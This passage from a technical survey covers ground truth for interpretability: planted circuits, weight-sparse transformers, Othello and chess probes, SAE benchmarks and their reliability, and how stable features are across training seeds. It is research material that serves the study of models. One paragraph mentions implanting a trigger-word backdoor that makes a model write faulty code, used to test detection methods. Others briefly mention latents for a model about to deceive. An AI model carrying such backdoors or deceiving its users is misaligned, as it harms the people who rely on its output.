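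Combining tasks can produce invalid inputs during interchange interventions. If the bracket task has four token types, numbered from 0, and the letter task has five, an intervention can switch an input to the bracket task while it still contains token 4, which is not valid in that task. Anders and Garriga-Alonso replaced such tokens with randomly chosen valid ones. The bracket task also needed specially built training data, because random strings of brackets are so rarely balanced that a network could be right about 99% of the time by always answering "no".

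They did not have time to check whether any neurons had become polysemantic or to train SAEs on the models. Sharing an MLP does not guarantee polysemantic neurons, since training could give each program its own neurons within the shared block. They also worried about how to interpret a failure. If an SAE does not find the planted variables, the SAE may be poor, or the variables may not be there in the expected form. Gupta and colleagues suggest planting variables in particular subspaces instead of whole components. That would help because researchers could confirm by intervention that each variable is where they put it before testing the SAE.

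### Circuits that nobody planted

Another approach is to let a network learn its own circuits but force them to be simple enough to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers at OpenAI on Python code while keeping most of the weights at zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do the task when everything else was fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers that predicted code equally well.

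One task was to close a list of numbers with one bracket, or with two if the list was nested. The circuit detects opening brackets, and an attention head averages these detections over all the tokens so far. A second head then checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. The network learned this method without being programmed to use it, and the method resembles the compiled "fraction of x" program, which also marks certain tokens and averages the marks.

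Averaging can cause the network to mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. If the nested list continues to 40 tokens without another opening bracket, its average falls to 0.05, below that of the short flat list. Gao and colleagues predicted that the network would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. Ordinary transformers of similar ability made the same mistake.

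This successful prediction is good evidence for their account, but a readable circuit still doesn't provide ground truth. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple, then spent about a day interpreting each. The descriptions they inferred could be wrong or incomplete. For example, the six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and components left out of the description account for another 1,217.

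*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the remaining weights can be explained one by one, unlike in ordinary transformers. However, weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

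Researchers can also implant a behaviour in an ordinary language model, for example by training it to write faulty code whenever the prompt contains a certain word. They then know the trigger and the response, but training determines how the network connects the two. They can use such a model to test whether a method detects the behaviour, but not whether it has found the right direction for the trigger, because that direction is unknown.

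### Are planted circuits like learned ones?

The bracket circuit suggests that training sometimes finds the kind of algorithm that people would plant. Khan and colleagues found some further evidence that results on planted circuits carry over to trained models. They tested their agents on a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, and one agent's explanations matched the reference answers for 8 of the circuit's 10 components. However, those answers came from an earlier analysis by other researchers, so this result only shows agreement with that analysis.

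Planted circuits also seem to differ from learned ones. In InterpBench's version of the "Kristi gave it to" circuit, copying a typical component from another run changed the output 99% of the time, compared with 1.4% for the published circuit in GPT-2 small. Part of the gap exists because InterpBench assigns each step to a whole layer, while the published circuit consists of single attention heads. But Gupta and colleagues also suspect that the computation in GPT-2 is more spread out or that some of its components duplicate each other. ACDC removes connections one at a time, so it should do best when each connection matters by itself. Its lead on InterpBench may therefore be smaller on language models.

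EAP may have the opposite problem, since its low score may partly come from a side effect of planting that ordinary networks do not share. EAP relies on gradients, and Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in the planted models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models until the models passed every intervention in the validation data. This weakens their argument that a method which fails on InterpBench will also fail on large language models.

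Researchers who tune their methods on InterpBench could also overfit to its peculiarities. Its programs are short, averaging 1.94 components in the 84 models Khan and colleagues used. Those models contain only 43 attention components in total, so at least 41 of the circuits have none and never move information between tokens. Many programs apply a function to each number, such as squaring it. Anders and Garriga-Alonso found that some of the early tasks did not work as intended and that others were pure memorisation. They considered five of the models the most robust.

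The usual protection against overfitting is to hold out some cases for a final test, but *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), which trains a network to locate circuits, found that InterpBench has too few distinct combinations of model and task for this. The paper adds new ones, uses 25 cases for development and holds out 16. It also keeps related cases on the same side of the split, so a method cannot score well on a held-out program just by having seen a close variant. Testing on ordinary language models as well, as the MIB benchmark does, would show whether a method works only on planted circuits.

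### One program at several sizes

To judge whether two laboratories have found the same feature, researchers need ground truth that covers two networks at once. InterpBench comes close in two ways. It contains the "fraction of x" program twice, once for longer sequences, and Gupta and colleagues trained a second set of planted models with Tracr's original architecture for their realism tests. Neither was meant for matching features between networks. None of these benchmarks plants one program at several widths and depths, and such a benchmark may not exist yet. The design below is an inference from the existing benchmarks' results.

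Researchers could plant the bracket program in networks with 64, 256 and 1,024 numbers per layer, and with two, four and eight layers, training each several times from different random starting weights. For every network, they would record which layer, component and direction hold each variable, such as the fraction of opening brackets. They would then use a method for comparing features to pair up the features of two networks, without giving it the record. The record would show whether two directions hold the same variable, even when the networks differ in width. Researchers could pair features one to one, as the MCC does, and count the correct pairs.

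The test also needs pairs that should not match. For example, two networks can add the same three numbers, one by first adding a and b and the other by first adding b and c. A method that compares only outputs would wrongly match their intermediate sums. The choice of inputs can also make different features look the same. In strings made only of brackets, the fractions of opening and closing brackets always add up to 1, so a method that compares features by the absolute value of their correlation could not tell them apart. Adding other tokens to the strings would let the two fractions vary separately.

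An eight-layer network may compute a variable in layer 2 and carry it unchanged through the residual stream until layer 7. The record would have to list every layer where the variable is present. Otherwise, a method that correctly found it in layer 5 would lose points.

Making a network wider would not by itself make the test harder, because the strictness loss keeps the extra components from doing anything. Researchers could use the extra components for other programs, so that the variables have to share components and perhaps directions. They could keep the number of programs fixed as width grows in one series of networks, and increase it with width in another. Comparing the two series would separate the effect of size from the effect of crowding.

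Some pairs should also differ in how finely they divide the same property. For example, a small network could count all opening brackets together, while a larger one counts round and square ones separately. The correct answer would be that one feature in the small network corresponds to two in the larger one. One laboratory's "deception" feature might relate in the same way to another's features for lying and withholding information, but with planted circuits the researchers would know the answer.

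Before using the networks, researchers would need to check that each planted circuit still works when they replace all the spare components together. Many InterpBench circuits did not work reliably under this test. Researchers would also need ordinary networks of the same sizes for comparison. Training time should not be an obstacle for small networks, since the InterpBench models usually took one to eight hours each on a single GPU. It is less clear whether SIIT would work in networks as wide as a modern language model, because even InterpBench's model for "Kristi gave it to" has only 64 numbers per layer.

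## Trained models with partly known contents

To avoid the side effects of planting a circuit, researchers can train a network normally on data from a process they understand completely. They then know the variables behind every input, but not which of these variables the network represents or what algorithm it runs.

### Board games

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used two transformers of the same design, with eight layers and 512 numbers per layer. One was trained on 20 million random games of Othello, in which players place discs on 64 squares and flip their opponent's discs by trapping them in a line. The other was trained on 16 million human chess games. Both models received only lists of moves.

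They trained more than 500 SAEs on each model and compared the latents with facts about the board, such as "there is a knight on f3". Chess has 768 such properties (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares), and Othello has 128. The first score, coverage, finds the latent that best detects each property and averages their F1 scores over all properties. The second, board reconstruction, uses every latent that is right about a property at least 95% of the time when it fires. A property counts as present if any of its latents fires, and the score is the F1 of the resulting board on new games.

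The two scores can differ a lot. Suppose a knight stands on f3 in 100 positions, and four latents each fire on a different 25 of them and nowhere else. Each latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, so its F1 is only 0.4. Together, the four latents detect the knight perfectly. The best results for each game show a gap of this kind:

| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
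|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on an untrained model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The SAEs captured most of the board, but they usually did not represent each property with a single latent. These scores also clearly separate trained models from untrained ones, unlike many measures of SAE quality.

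Karvonen and colleagues wrote the list of properties themselves, and their list didn't fully match what the models had learned. Latents usually tracked pieces relative to the player about to move, as in "my king is pinned" instead of "the white king is pinned", so they used only activations from just before White's moves. If they had pooled activations from before both players' moves and looked for white pieces, the same SAEs would probably have scored much worse.

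*MetaOthello* (2026) describes a working definition of a "world model" as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of the process behind the data. The Othello model comes close to meeting this definition, but a model can meet it without using the board it represents. Li and colleagues found better evidence of use in an experiment recounted in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). When they edited the board encoded in the activations, the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. Their probes were nonlinear and so might have worked out the board themselves, but Nanda and colleagues later recovered it with linear probes.

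Other Othello models may rely less on the board. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, summarize work by Vafa and colleagues on a model trained on championship games. The model could predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that led to the same board. When Vafa and colleagues replaced a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, the model produced mostly invalid games. Cao and colleagues conclude that a model can have near-perfect scores for legal moves and board decoding while probably memorizing patterns in its training games.

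Part of a probe's score may also come directly from the input. An Othello transcript names every square on which a player has placed a disc, and discs never leave the board, so the list of moves already shows which squares are occupied. Only the colours need calculation. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each probe score with a floor, which is what simple inputs predict by themselves, and a ceiling, which is the most that the full input could predict:

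share of headroom recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In one of Garg's experiments, a probe's R² (the share of variance it explains) fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the data changed. But the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09 and the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, so the share of the gap between them that the probe recovered rose from 0.78 to 0.82. R² fell because the new data contained less information, not because the representation had become worse. Garg also rechecked four well-known probing studies, including one on Othello, against a floor computed from the text alone. Some of their claims held up, but the text largely explained others.

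### Formal languages

In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) found latents that matched known variables but had no effect on the model. They trained two-layer transformers on three artificial languages with known grammars: matched brackets of two kinds, arithmetic expressions with the operator first, and simple English sentences. More than 99% of the strings the models generated were valid.

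To complete an arithmetic expression, a model must track how many parts are still missing. One SAE had a latent that fired exactly when one part was missing. Others had latents for adjectives and the other parts of speech in the English grammar. However, SAEs with the classic sparsity penalty consistently failed to learn interpretable latents, and TopK SAEs were sensitive to small design choices. When the English model ran on TopK reconstructions, 92% of its sentences were valid without normalization, but only 0.4% when both the SAE's inputs and reconstructions were normalized.

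Menon and colleagues then gave the arithmetic model an expression with four parts missing and set the "one part missing" latent to its maximum value. If the model used this latent to count, it should have added one part and stopped. It still added four, as it did when they set the latent to zero or a large negative value. Forcing the adjective latent up or down also had almost no effect on the mix of words in the English model's sentences.

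In these tests, the model's second layer received only the SAE's reconstruction, so any information it used for counting must have been available from other latents. Something similar may explain the adjective result, since the model could identify adjectives from latents for individual words. Menon and colleagues also added a term to the SAE's loss that favours latents with causal effects. This often produced such latents, but they describe the method as a proof of concept.

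A part of speech may also not correspond to a single direction. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) used the same English grammar and found that parts of speech form clusters that span different numbers of dimensions. A TopK SAE therefore needs a different k for each part of speech.

### Hidden Markov processes

A hidden Markov process moves between hidden states and emits a token at each step. For example, a process might repeatedly emit 0, then 1, then a random bit. An observer who joins partway through and sees a 1 can't tell whether it was the fixed 1 or a random one. The fixed 1 is twice as likely, because the random bit is 1 half the time. The observer should therefore assign probability 2/3 to the random bit coming next and 1/3 to the fixed 0. These probabilities are the observer's belief state.

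Different belief states can give the same prediction for the next token. After seeing 0 then 1, the observer knows that a random digit comes next. After seeing 1 then 0, the observer knows that either the fixed 0 or the fixed 1 comes next, with equal probability. The chance of a 0 is one half in both cases, but the observer's predictions for later digits differ.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained transformers on such processes and used linear regression to predict the correct belief state from the activations. For one process with three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a fractal pattern inside a triangle. They found nearly the same pattern in a plane within the 64-dimensional residual stream. The pattern still appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest,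 but disappeared when they shuffled the beliefs among inputs.

A second process emits two random bits and then their XOR. It has 36 belief states, many of which predict the same next token. The full pattern appeared in the combined activations of all layers but not in any single layer. Distances between these representations matched the distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) much better than those between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31).

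Shai and colleagues recovered a belief about the process rather than its hidden state, which often can't be known from the tokens. Researchers who looked for one latent for each of the three hidden states would have been using the wrong ground truth. The regression shows that the beliefs are readable, but it doesn't show that later layers use them.

In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) explain why a model might represent information it doesn't need to predict the next token. The information may help the model predict later tokens, because later positions can access it through attention. A transformer also uses the same weights at every position, so a computation it learned because it helps at one position runs at all the others too.

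They tested this on Othello squares that don't affect which moves are currently legal. Linear probes read these squares less accurately than the squares that matter. By replaying training, they estimated how much each source of training signal had contributed to the representations. Predicting the next move made a clearly positive contribution for squares that mattered (95% interval 2.85 to 12.38), but the interval for the others (−4.69 to 2.74) is compatible with no contribution. Shared weights contributed positively to both. A probe can therefore find a variable at a position where it doesn't help the model predict the next move.

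### Labelled concepts in language models

No known process generates ordinary text, so researchers who study language models usually choose a task and label its inputs. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) used a task for which a circuit in GPT-2 small had already been published. The model completes prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". They wrote the prompts from templates, so they knew three attributes of each one: the name that should come next, the repeated name, and which of the two came first.

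They used these labels to build a supervised dictionary. The direction for each value of an attribute is the average activation on prompts with that value, minus the average over all prompts. To change the correct answer from Mary to Anna, they edited an activation a as follows:

edited a = a − (direction for Mary) + (direction for Anna)

They compared each edit with replacing the whole activation by one from a prompt that had the new value. The model gave the same answer with both methods more than 80% of the time. This shows that a good dictionary for the task exists, so if an SAE does worse, the reason isn't simply that the model lacks suitable directions.

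Makelov and colleagues ignored what the latents seemed to mean, to avoid penalizing SAEs for dividing the information differently. For each prompt, they chose a few latents to remove or add so that the activation came as close as possible to the target. With SAEs trained on the task's own prompts, up to six of these edits could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the correct answer. SAEs trained on general web text often needed 32 or more edits, and performed about as well as task-specific SAEs whose directions were random and fixed.

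They had not tuned these SAEs thoroughly. In the conference version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) report that two newer designs, TopK and Gated SAEs, are competitive with the supervised dictionary. A Gated SAE decides separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. The poor results from 2024 were therefore at least partly due to the SAEs they used.

*RAVEL* (2024) tests whether a method can change one fact about an entity, such as a city's country, while leaving others, such as its language, alone. The labels are known facts about the entities. RAVEL compared five families of methods on Llama 2 7B, and the best was a version of distributed alignment search (DAS) trained on several objectives at once. DAS is a supervised method that learns a rotation of the activations so that interchange interventions give the predicted output.

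*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has two tracks covering four tasks and five models. One track tests how well methods locate the variables of a proposed algorithm for the task. Each submission specifies a location and a way to translate the activation there into variables, and the score depends on whether changing a variable changes the output as the algorithm predicts. DAS scored highest here too, while SAE latents did no better than individual neurons.

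MIB's other track tests methods for finding circuits, and scores them on how well their circuits of different sizes preserve the model's behaviour. The best methods either estimated each component's importance or learned which components to keep. EAP also estimates importance, so these results give some reason to think that EAP's low score on InterpBench was specific to planted circuits.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports newer results on both tracks. Combining several methods improved the search for circuits, and nonlinear maps substantially improved the search for variables. Given what Sutter and colleagues proved about flexible maps, the improvement from nonlinear maps is harder to interpret unless the maps also work on new kinds of input.

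*AxBench* (2025) compares ways to steer a model, which means pushing its output towards a concept. Its labelled examples come from a language model responding to instructions both normally and with a given concept worked in. Simple baselines outperformed SAEs. According to Chanin, the baselines included putting the concept in the prompt and adding the difference between the average activations with and without the concept. Prompting doesn't involve a feature, so its success is stronger evidence about which method is useful for steering than about whether SAEs find the model's features.

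Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly dispute this result. When they used supervision to choose and label latents, SAEs came close to AxBench's reference score for LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning. This suggests that some of the SAEs' poor performance came from badly chosen or labelled latents rather than from the dictionaries themselves. But the SAEs needed supervision to do well, which removes part of their advantage over supervised methods.

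Rager, Karvonen and colleagues (2024) released eight tests for SAEs in *SAEBench*, with results for more than 200 SAEs on Pythia-70m and Gemma 2 2B. They found no single best SAE, because the ranking depended on the task, and they chose not to combine the scores into one number. Many of the labels come from text collections sorted by properties such as language or profession. The full paper, *SAEBench* (2025), also includes a version of RAVEL and a test for feature absorption.

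These benchmarks assume different definitions of a feature:

| Benchmark | What counts as a feature | Source of labels | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board games (Karvonen and colleagues) | A nameable property, detected by one latent or several | Replayed games | Othello and chess transformers |
| Supervised dictionaries (Makelov and colleagues) | A direction for each value of an attribute | Prompt templates | GPT-2 small (2019) |
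| RAVEL | Any structure that controls one attribute without disturbing others | Known facts about entities | Llama 2 7B (2023) |
| MIB, variable track | A computational primitive, meaning a variable in a proposed algorithm | The proposed algorithm | Five models across the two tracks, released by April 2025 |
| AxBench | A direction or latent that steers towards a named concept | Texts written by a language model | Models released by January 2025 |
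| SAEBench | An SAE latent, usually matched to a nameable property | Mostly labelled text collections | Pythia-70m (2023), Gemma 2 2B (2024) |

A method can therefore do well on one benchmark and badly on another. For example, a dictionary with a separate latent for every combination of country and language, like the nine latents for coloured shapes, would do badly on RAVEL because no latent controls the country alone. The models are also small or old by current standards, so these rankings may not hold for the largest language models.

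### Are the benchmarks reliable?

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, from May 2026, Chanin audited six of SAEBench's tests. Two of them depend on switching off a chosen number of latents, N, which is normally 10:

- Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) starts with one probe for each of several classes, such as professions. It switches off the latents that most damage one probe, such as the one for nurses, and measures how much more that probe suffers than the others.
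- Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) starts with a probe trained on biased data, such as texts in which all the doctors are men. It switches off the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.

Chanin first ran each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. Since the SAE didn't change, any variation in the scores was noise. If one score has a standard deviation of s, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of √2 × s. Because s is estimated from only five runs, the scores of two SAEs tested once each must differ by about 2.78 × √2 × s, or 3.93s, for 95% confidence that the SAEs differ.

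| Test | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, N = 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

Sparse probing measures how well a few latents can detect a labelled concept. The newer sae-probes version uses 113 data sets instead of 5, which is probably partly why it is less noisy. For TPP with N = 50, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score. Even the ordinary probing test can't reliably detect small differences in a single run. Detecting a gap as small as the one between trained SAEs and random decoders on Gemma takes several runs of each, which Korznikov and colleagues had.

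To check whether the tests agree with ground truth, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench and compared the tests' rankings with the SAEs' MCC, which measures how well they recovered the true directions. A rank correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement. Sparse probing for single features reached 0.70 with one latent and 0.76 with four. TPP's correlation was −0.03 at N = 10 and 0.60 at N = 500. But at N = 500 it was even higher, 0.71, when the test used features that the SAEs were too small to be expected to learn. SCR's correlation was 0.65 at N = 10 and −0.64 at N = 500, where SAEs with higher MCC tended to get lower SCR scores.

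SCR also failed a simpler check. Chanin built a perfect SAE from the true directions and firings, and SCR at N = 10 ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. One possible reason is that a perfect SAE needs only one latent for the unwanted feature, so switching off nine more removes information the probe needs.

Finally, Chanin trained four quite different SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and tested each at 28 points during training. At N = 500, both TPP and SCR fell as training continued. SCR also fell at N = 10 for two of the four. Chanin takes this as a clear sign that the tests are faulty, but an SAE's quality could also decline in some respects during training, because absorption lowers the loss. The perfect SAE's low ranking is stronger evidence against SCR, because the right answer is known in that case.

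Chanin's advice to stop using TPP and SCR is still well supported, because each fails in several independent ways. TPP at its usual setting shows no relation to how well an SAE recovers the true directions. SCR's correlation at its usual setting ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin varied the synthetic data, so we can't know in advance whether to trust it on a language model.

The remaining tests do not reliably detect the small differences that SAE designers usually care about. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design, three times each, and calculated 34 scores. Only seven distinguished the variants with confidence: four measures of reconstruction, sae-probes with one or five latents, and RAVEL's combined score. On several others, including SCR at N = 10, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs. Sparse probing scores also saturate. On the synthetic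 data with 16 latents, almost every SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

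## Comparing features across training runs, dictionary sizes and models

Two training runs of the same SAE design can produce different benchmark scores and different dictionaries. Training starts from random weights set by a seed, and a new seed can lead to different latents. Before a laboratory looks for its "deception" latent in someone else's model, it needs to know whether retraining the SAE on its own model would produce that latent again.

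### Same model, new seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their seeds and saw the same activations in the same order. They matched the latents of two SAEs one to one, as the MCC does, once by decoder direction and once by encoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents shared 42% of them in Pythia-160M, and two with 131,072 latents shared 30% in Llama 3 8B.

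Training SAEs with more seeds reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents seemed meaningful. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its cosine similarity with its assigned partner in another SAE was only 0.10. A single training run therefore probably misses many features that people could understand.

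Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, are more optimistic. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M and used the MCC to compare pairs of learned dictionaries. TopK SAEs scored about 0.80. Song and colleagues want researchers to report this score routinely, broken down by how often the latents fire. Otherwise, every new SAE has to be labelled from scratch, and nobody can tell whether a circuit built from latents would reappear after retraining.

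A mean of 0.80 and a shared fraction of 42% can be compatible. Suppose a dictionary has ten latents, six with a decoder cosine of 0.95 with their partners and four with 0.55. The mean is 0.79, and 60% of the latents have a match at a cut-off of 0.7. If two of those six have encoder cosines below 0.7, only 40% pass Paulo and Belrose's test. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports all three kinds of score for the same SAEs, which avoids confusion between them.

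The SAEs also differed. Song and colleagues tried many settings for each design and kept those that gave the highest consistency, so 0.80 is an attainable score rather than a typical one. Their dictionaries were half the size of those Paulo and Belrose compared on the same model, and Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlap less. Latents that rarely fire may explain part of this. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, latents that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine of 0.51 with their partners, while those that fired more than 26,700 times per million had 0.96. If most of the extra latents in a larger dictionary represent rare features, its average cosine should be lower.

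Song and colleagues also use agreement between runs as a proxy for agreement with the true features. In their synthetic experiments the two usually rose and fell together, but not always by the same amount. With 160 latents for 80 true features, each dictionary matched the truth with a score of 0.95, but two dictionaries matched each other with a score of only 0.77, because runs can use spare latents differently. With absorption, runs may instead agree because they have all learned the same wrong dictionary, so high agreement does not show that individual latents are right. Low agreement is still a good reason to distrust them.

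### Which latents come back?

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured recurrence latent by latent. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to a given latent. They called a latent stable if it recurred in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%. About half were stable and a tenth unstable. They then repeated the test for other designs, always with 16,384 latents:

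| Design | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (ReLU) | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |

The standard SAE design is by far the most stable, but it reconstructs the activations less well. Paulo and Belrose also found it more stable than TopK, whereas Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent. Dead or nearly dead latents may explain the disagreement. Many latents in Song and colleagues' standard SAEs hardly ever fired, which lowered the average consistency, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues added a loss term that revives inactive latents.

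Longer training reduces the instability but does not remove it. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data for the TopK design from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%.

Unstable latents may still reflect real structure. For example, one run may place its latents for the weekday circle on the days, and another may place them between the days. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane. Nearly every run recovered the 80 features outside the plane. Latents for the 20 inside it recurred only about 25% of the time, even though the runs agreed on the plane better than chance would predict.

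Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2. The unstable latents were concentrated in fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the subspace that best fitted the unstable latents of one run fitted those of other runs almost as well. The unstable latents of different runs therefore seem to cover the same region of activation space but divide it up differently. The researchers caution that this doesn't prove every unstable latent has the same origin.

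Losing an unstable latent usually does little damage to a model's predictions. In GPT-2, switching off unstable latents did much less damage than switching off stable ones, even with four times as many unstable latents switched off to allow for how rarely they fire. However, the damage was averaged over ordinary text, and a latent that fires only when a model is about to deceive someone would hardly affect that average. A safety researcher therefore could not dismiss such a latent for being unstable.

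Recurrence also distinguishes trained models from models with random weights, which many measures of SAE quality fail to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues gave GPT-2 random weights and trained new SAEs on it, the share of stable latents fell sharply, but automatically written descriptions of the latents could still score well.

### What random directions would score

Any similarity score needs a baseline, because the best match in a large dictionary will look somewhat similar by luck. In d dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages zero and typically differs from it by about 1/√d. The best match among N random directions is much closer, with a cosine near

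√(2 ln N / d)

For a dictionary of 16,384 latents, 2 ln N is 19.4. GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M have 768 numbers per layer, and Gemma 2 2B has 2,304:

768 dimensions: √(19.4 / 768) ≈ 0.16

2,304 dimensions: √(19.4 / 2,304) ≈ 0.09

The formula gives slightly high values, but the comparison between widths holds. A best-match cosine of 0.30 is about twice the chance level in GPT-2 small and more than three times the chance level in Gemma 2 2B. The same raw score therefore means different things in the two models, even if researchers calculated it the same way.

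Song and colleagues' 0.80 is far above chance on this measure, and so is the usual cut-off of 0.7. Lower scores are harder to interpret because the chance level depends on the size of the layer. *PhysSAE* (2026) reports a mean matched cosine of about 0.35 between SAEs trained from different seeds on networks that solve physics equations. In a layer of 768 numbers, that would be about twice the chance level. But with 512 random directions in a layer of 64 numbers, the best matches would average nearly 0.4.

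Random directions are also a lenient baseline, because real activations do not spread evenly over all dimensions. GPT-2's unstable latents occupy only about 60% of its 768 dimensions, by one measure. Confining 16,384 random directions to 460 dimensions would raise the chance level from 0.16 to about 0.2. An SAE trained on a copy of the model with random weights is a stricter baseline, because it keeps the architecture and text the same and removes only what the model has learned.

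### Shared starting points

Shared starting weights, like chance, can produce misleading agreement. Two SAEs that start from the same random weights may resemble each other because neither has moved very far from them. Archetypal SAEs, which tie each direction to examples in the data, appeared to make features consistent across seeds, but *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes their stability to shared starting weights. Paulo and Belrose also learned from the Gemma Scope team that every SAE in that collection had started from the same seed, and they suspect this helped another group match latents between neighbouring layers.

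Latent numbering can show that two dictionaries were trained from the same starting point. The numbers are arbitrary, so matching latents in independently trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents should have the same number only about once in 16,384 cases. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) reports retraining SAEs for PaliGemma 2, an image-and-text model, with a new seed and a new data order. The average cosine between latents with the same number was 0.93, and more than 99.5% of latents had their best match at their own number. Both runs almost certainly started from a common dictionary, presumably the one for the underlying language model, since the paper reports how far each latent rotated from its counterpart there. The result shows that this adaptation is repeatable, but not that an SAE trained from scratch would find the same latents.

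A shared start also complicates the evidence on how much data an SAE needs. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million activations from Gemma 2 2B and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. The SAE trained on 5 million reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, but only 2% of BatchTopK latents passed Paulo and Belrose's test. At 50 million, only 29% passed.

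A looser comparison shows some agreement early in training. At 5 million activations, the encoder and decoder matchings already gave the same partner for 67% of the latents, and the average decoder cosine was 0.45, about five times the chance level. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that an SAE learns recognizable counterparts before it learns their exact directions. But two of their three example pairs have the same index number in both dictionaries, which suggests that the runs shared their starting weights. In one of these two pairs, the average cosine is below 0.2 and the descriptions differ. Some of the early agreement may therefore come from the starting weights.

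Dictionaries can reconstruct well without sharing the same latents. A conclusion about a model can also be more stable than the dictionary used to reach it. *PhysSAE* reports that the physics networks localised their computations to a similar degree across training runs, even though SAEs trained on the same network learned different individual directions.

### Larger dictionaries

Dictionaries of different sizes are harder to compare, because they cannot match completely. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an early example in which a small SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, while a larger one had separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. This is called feature splitting. If it were the only difference, researchers could treat a larger dictionary as a more detailed version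 of a smaller one.

Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find canonical units, meaning a set of features that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They tested completeness by "stitching" latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Suppose an activation contains "dog" and "make sure", each at strength 1, and the small SAE represents only "dog". Adding the larger SAE's "make sure" latent fixes the omission. But if the researcher adds its "dog" latent, the reconstruction will contain "dog" twice unless the small SAE's own "dog" latent is removed at the same time.

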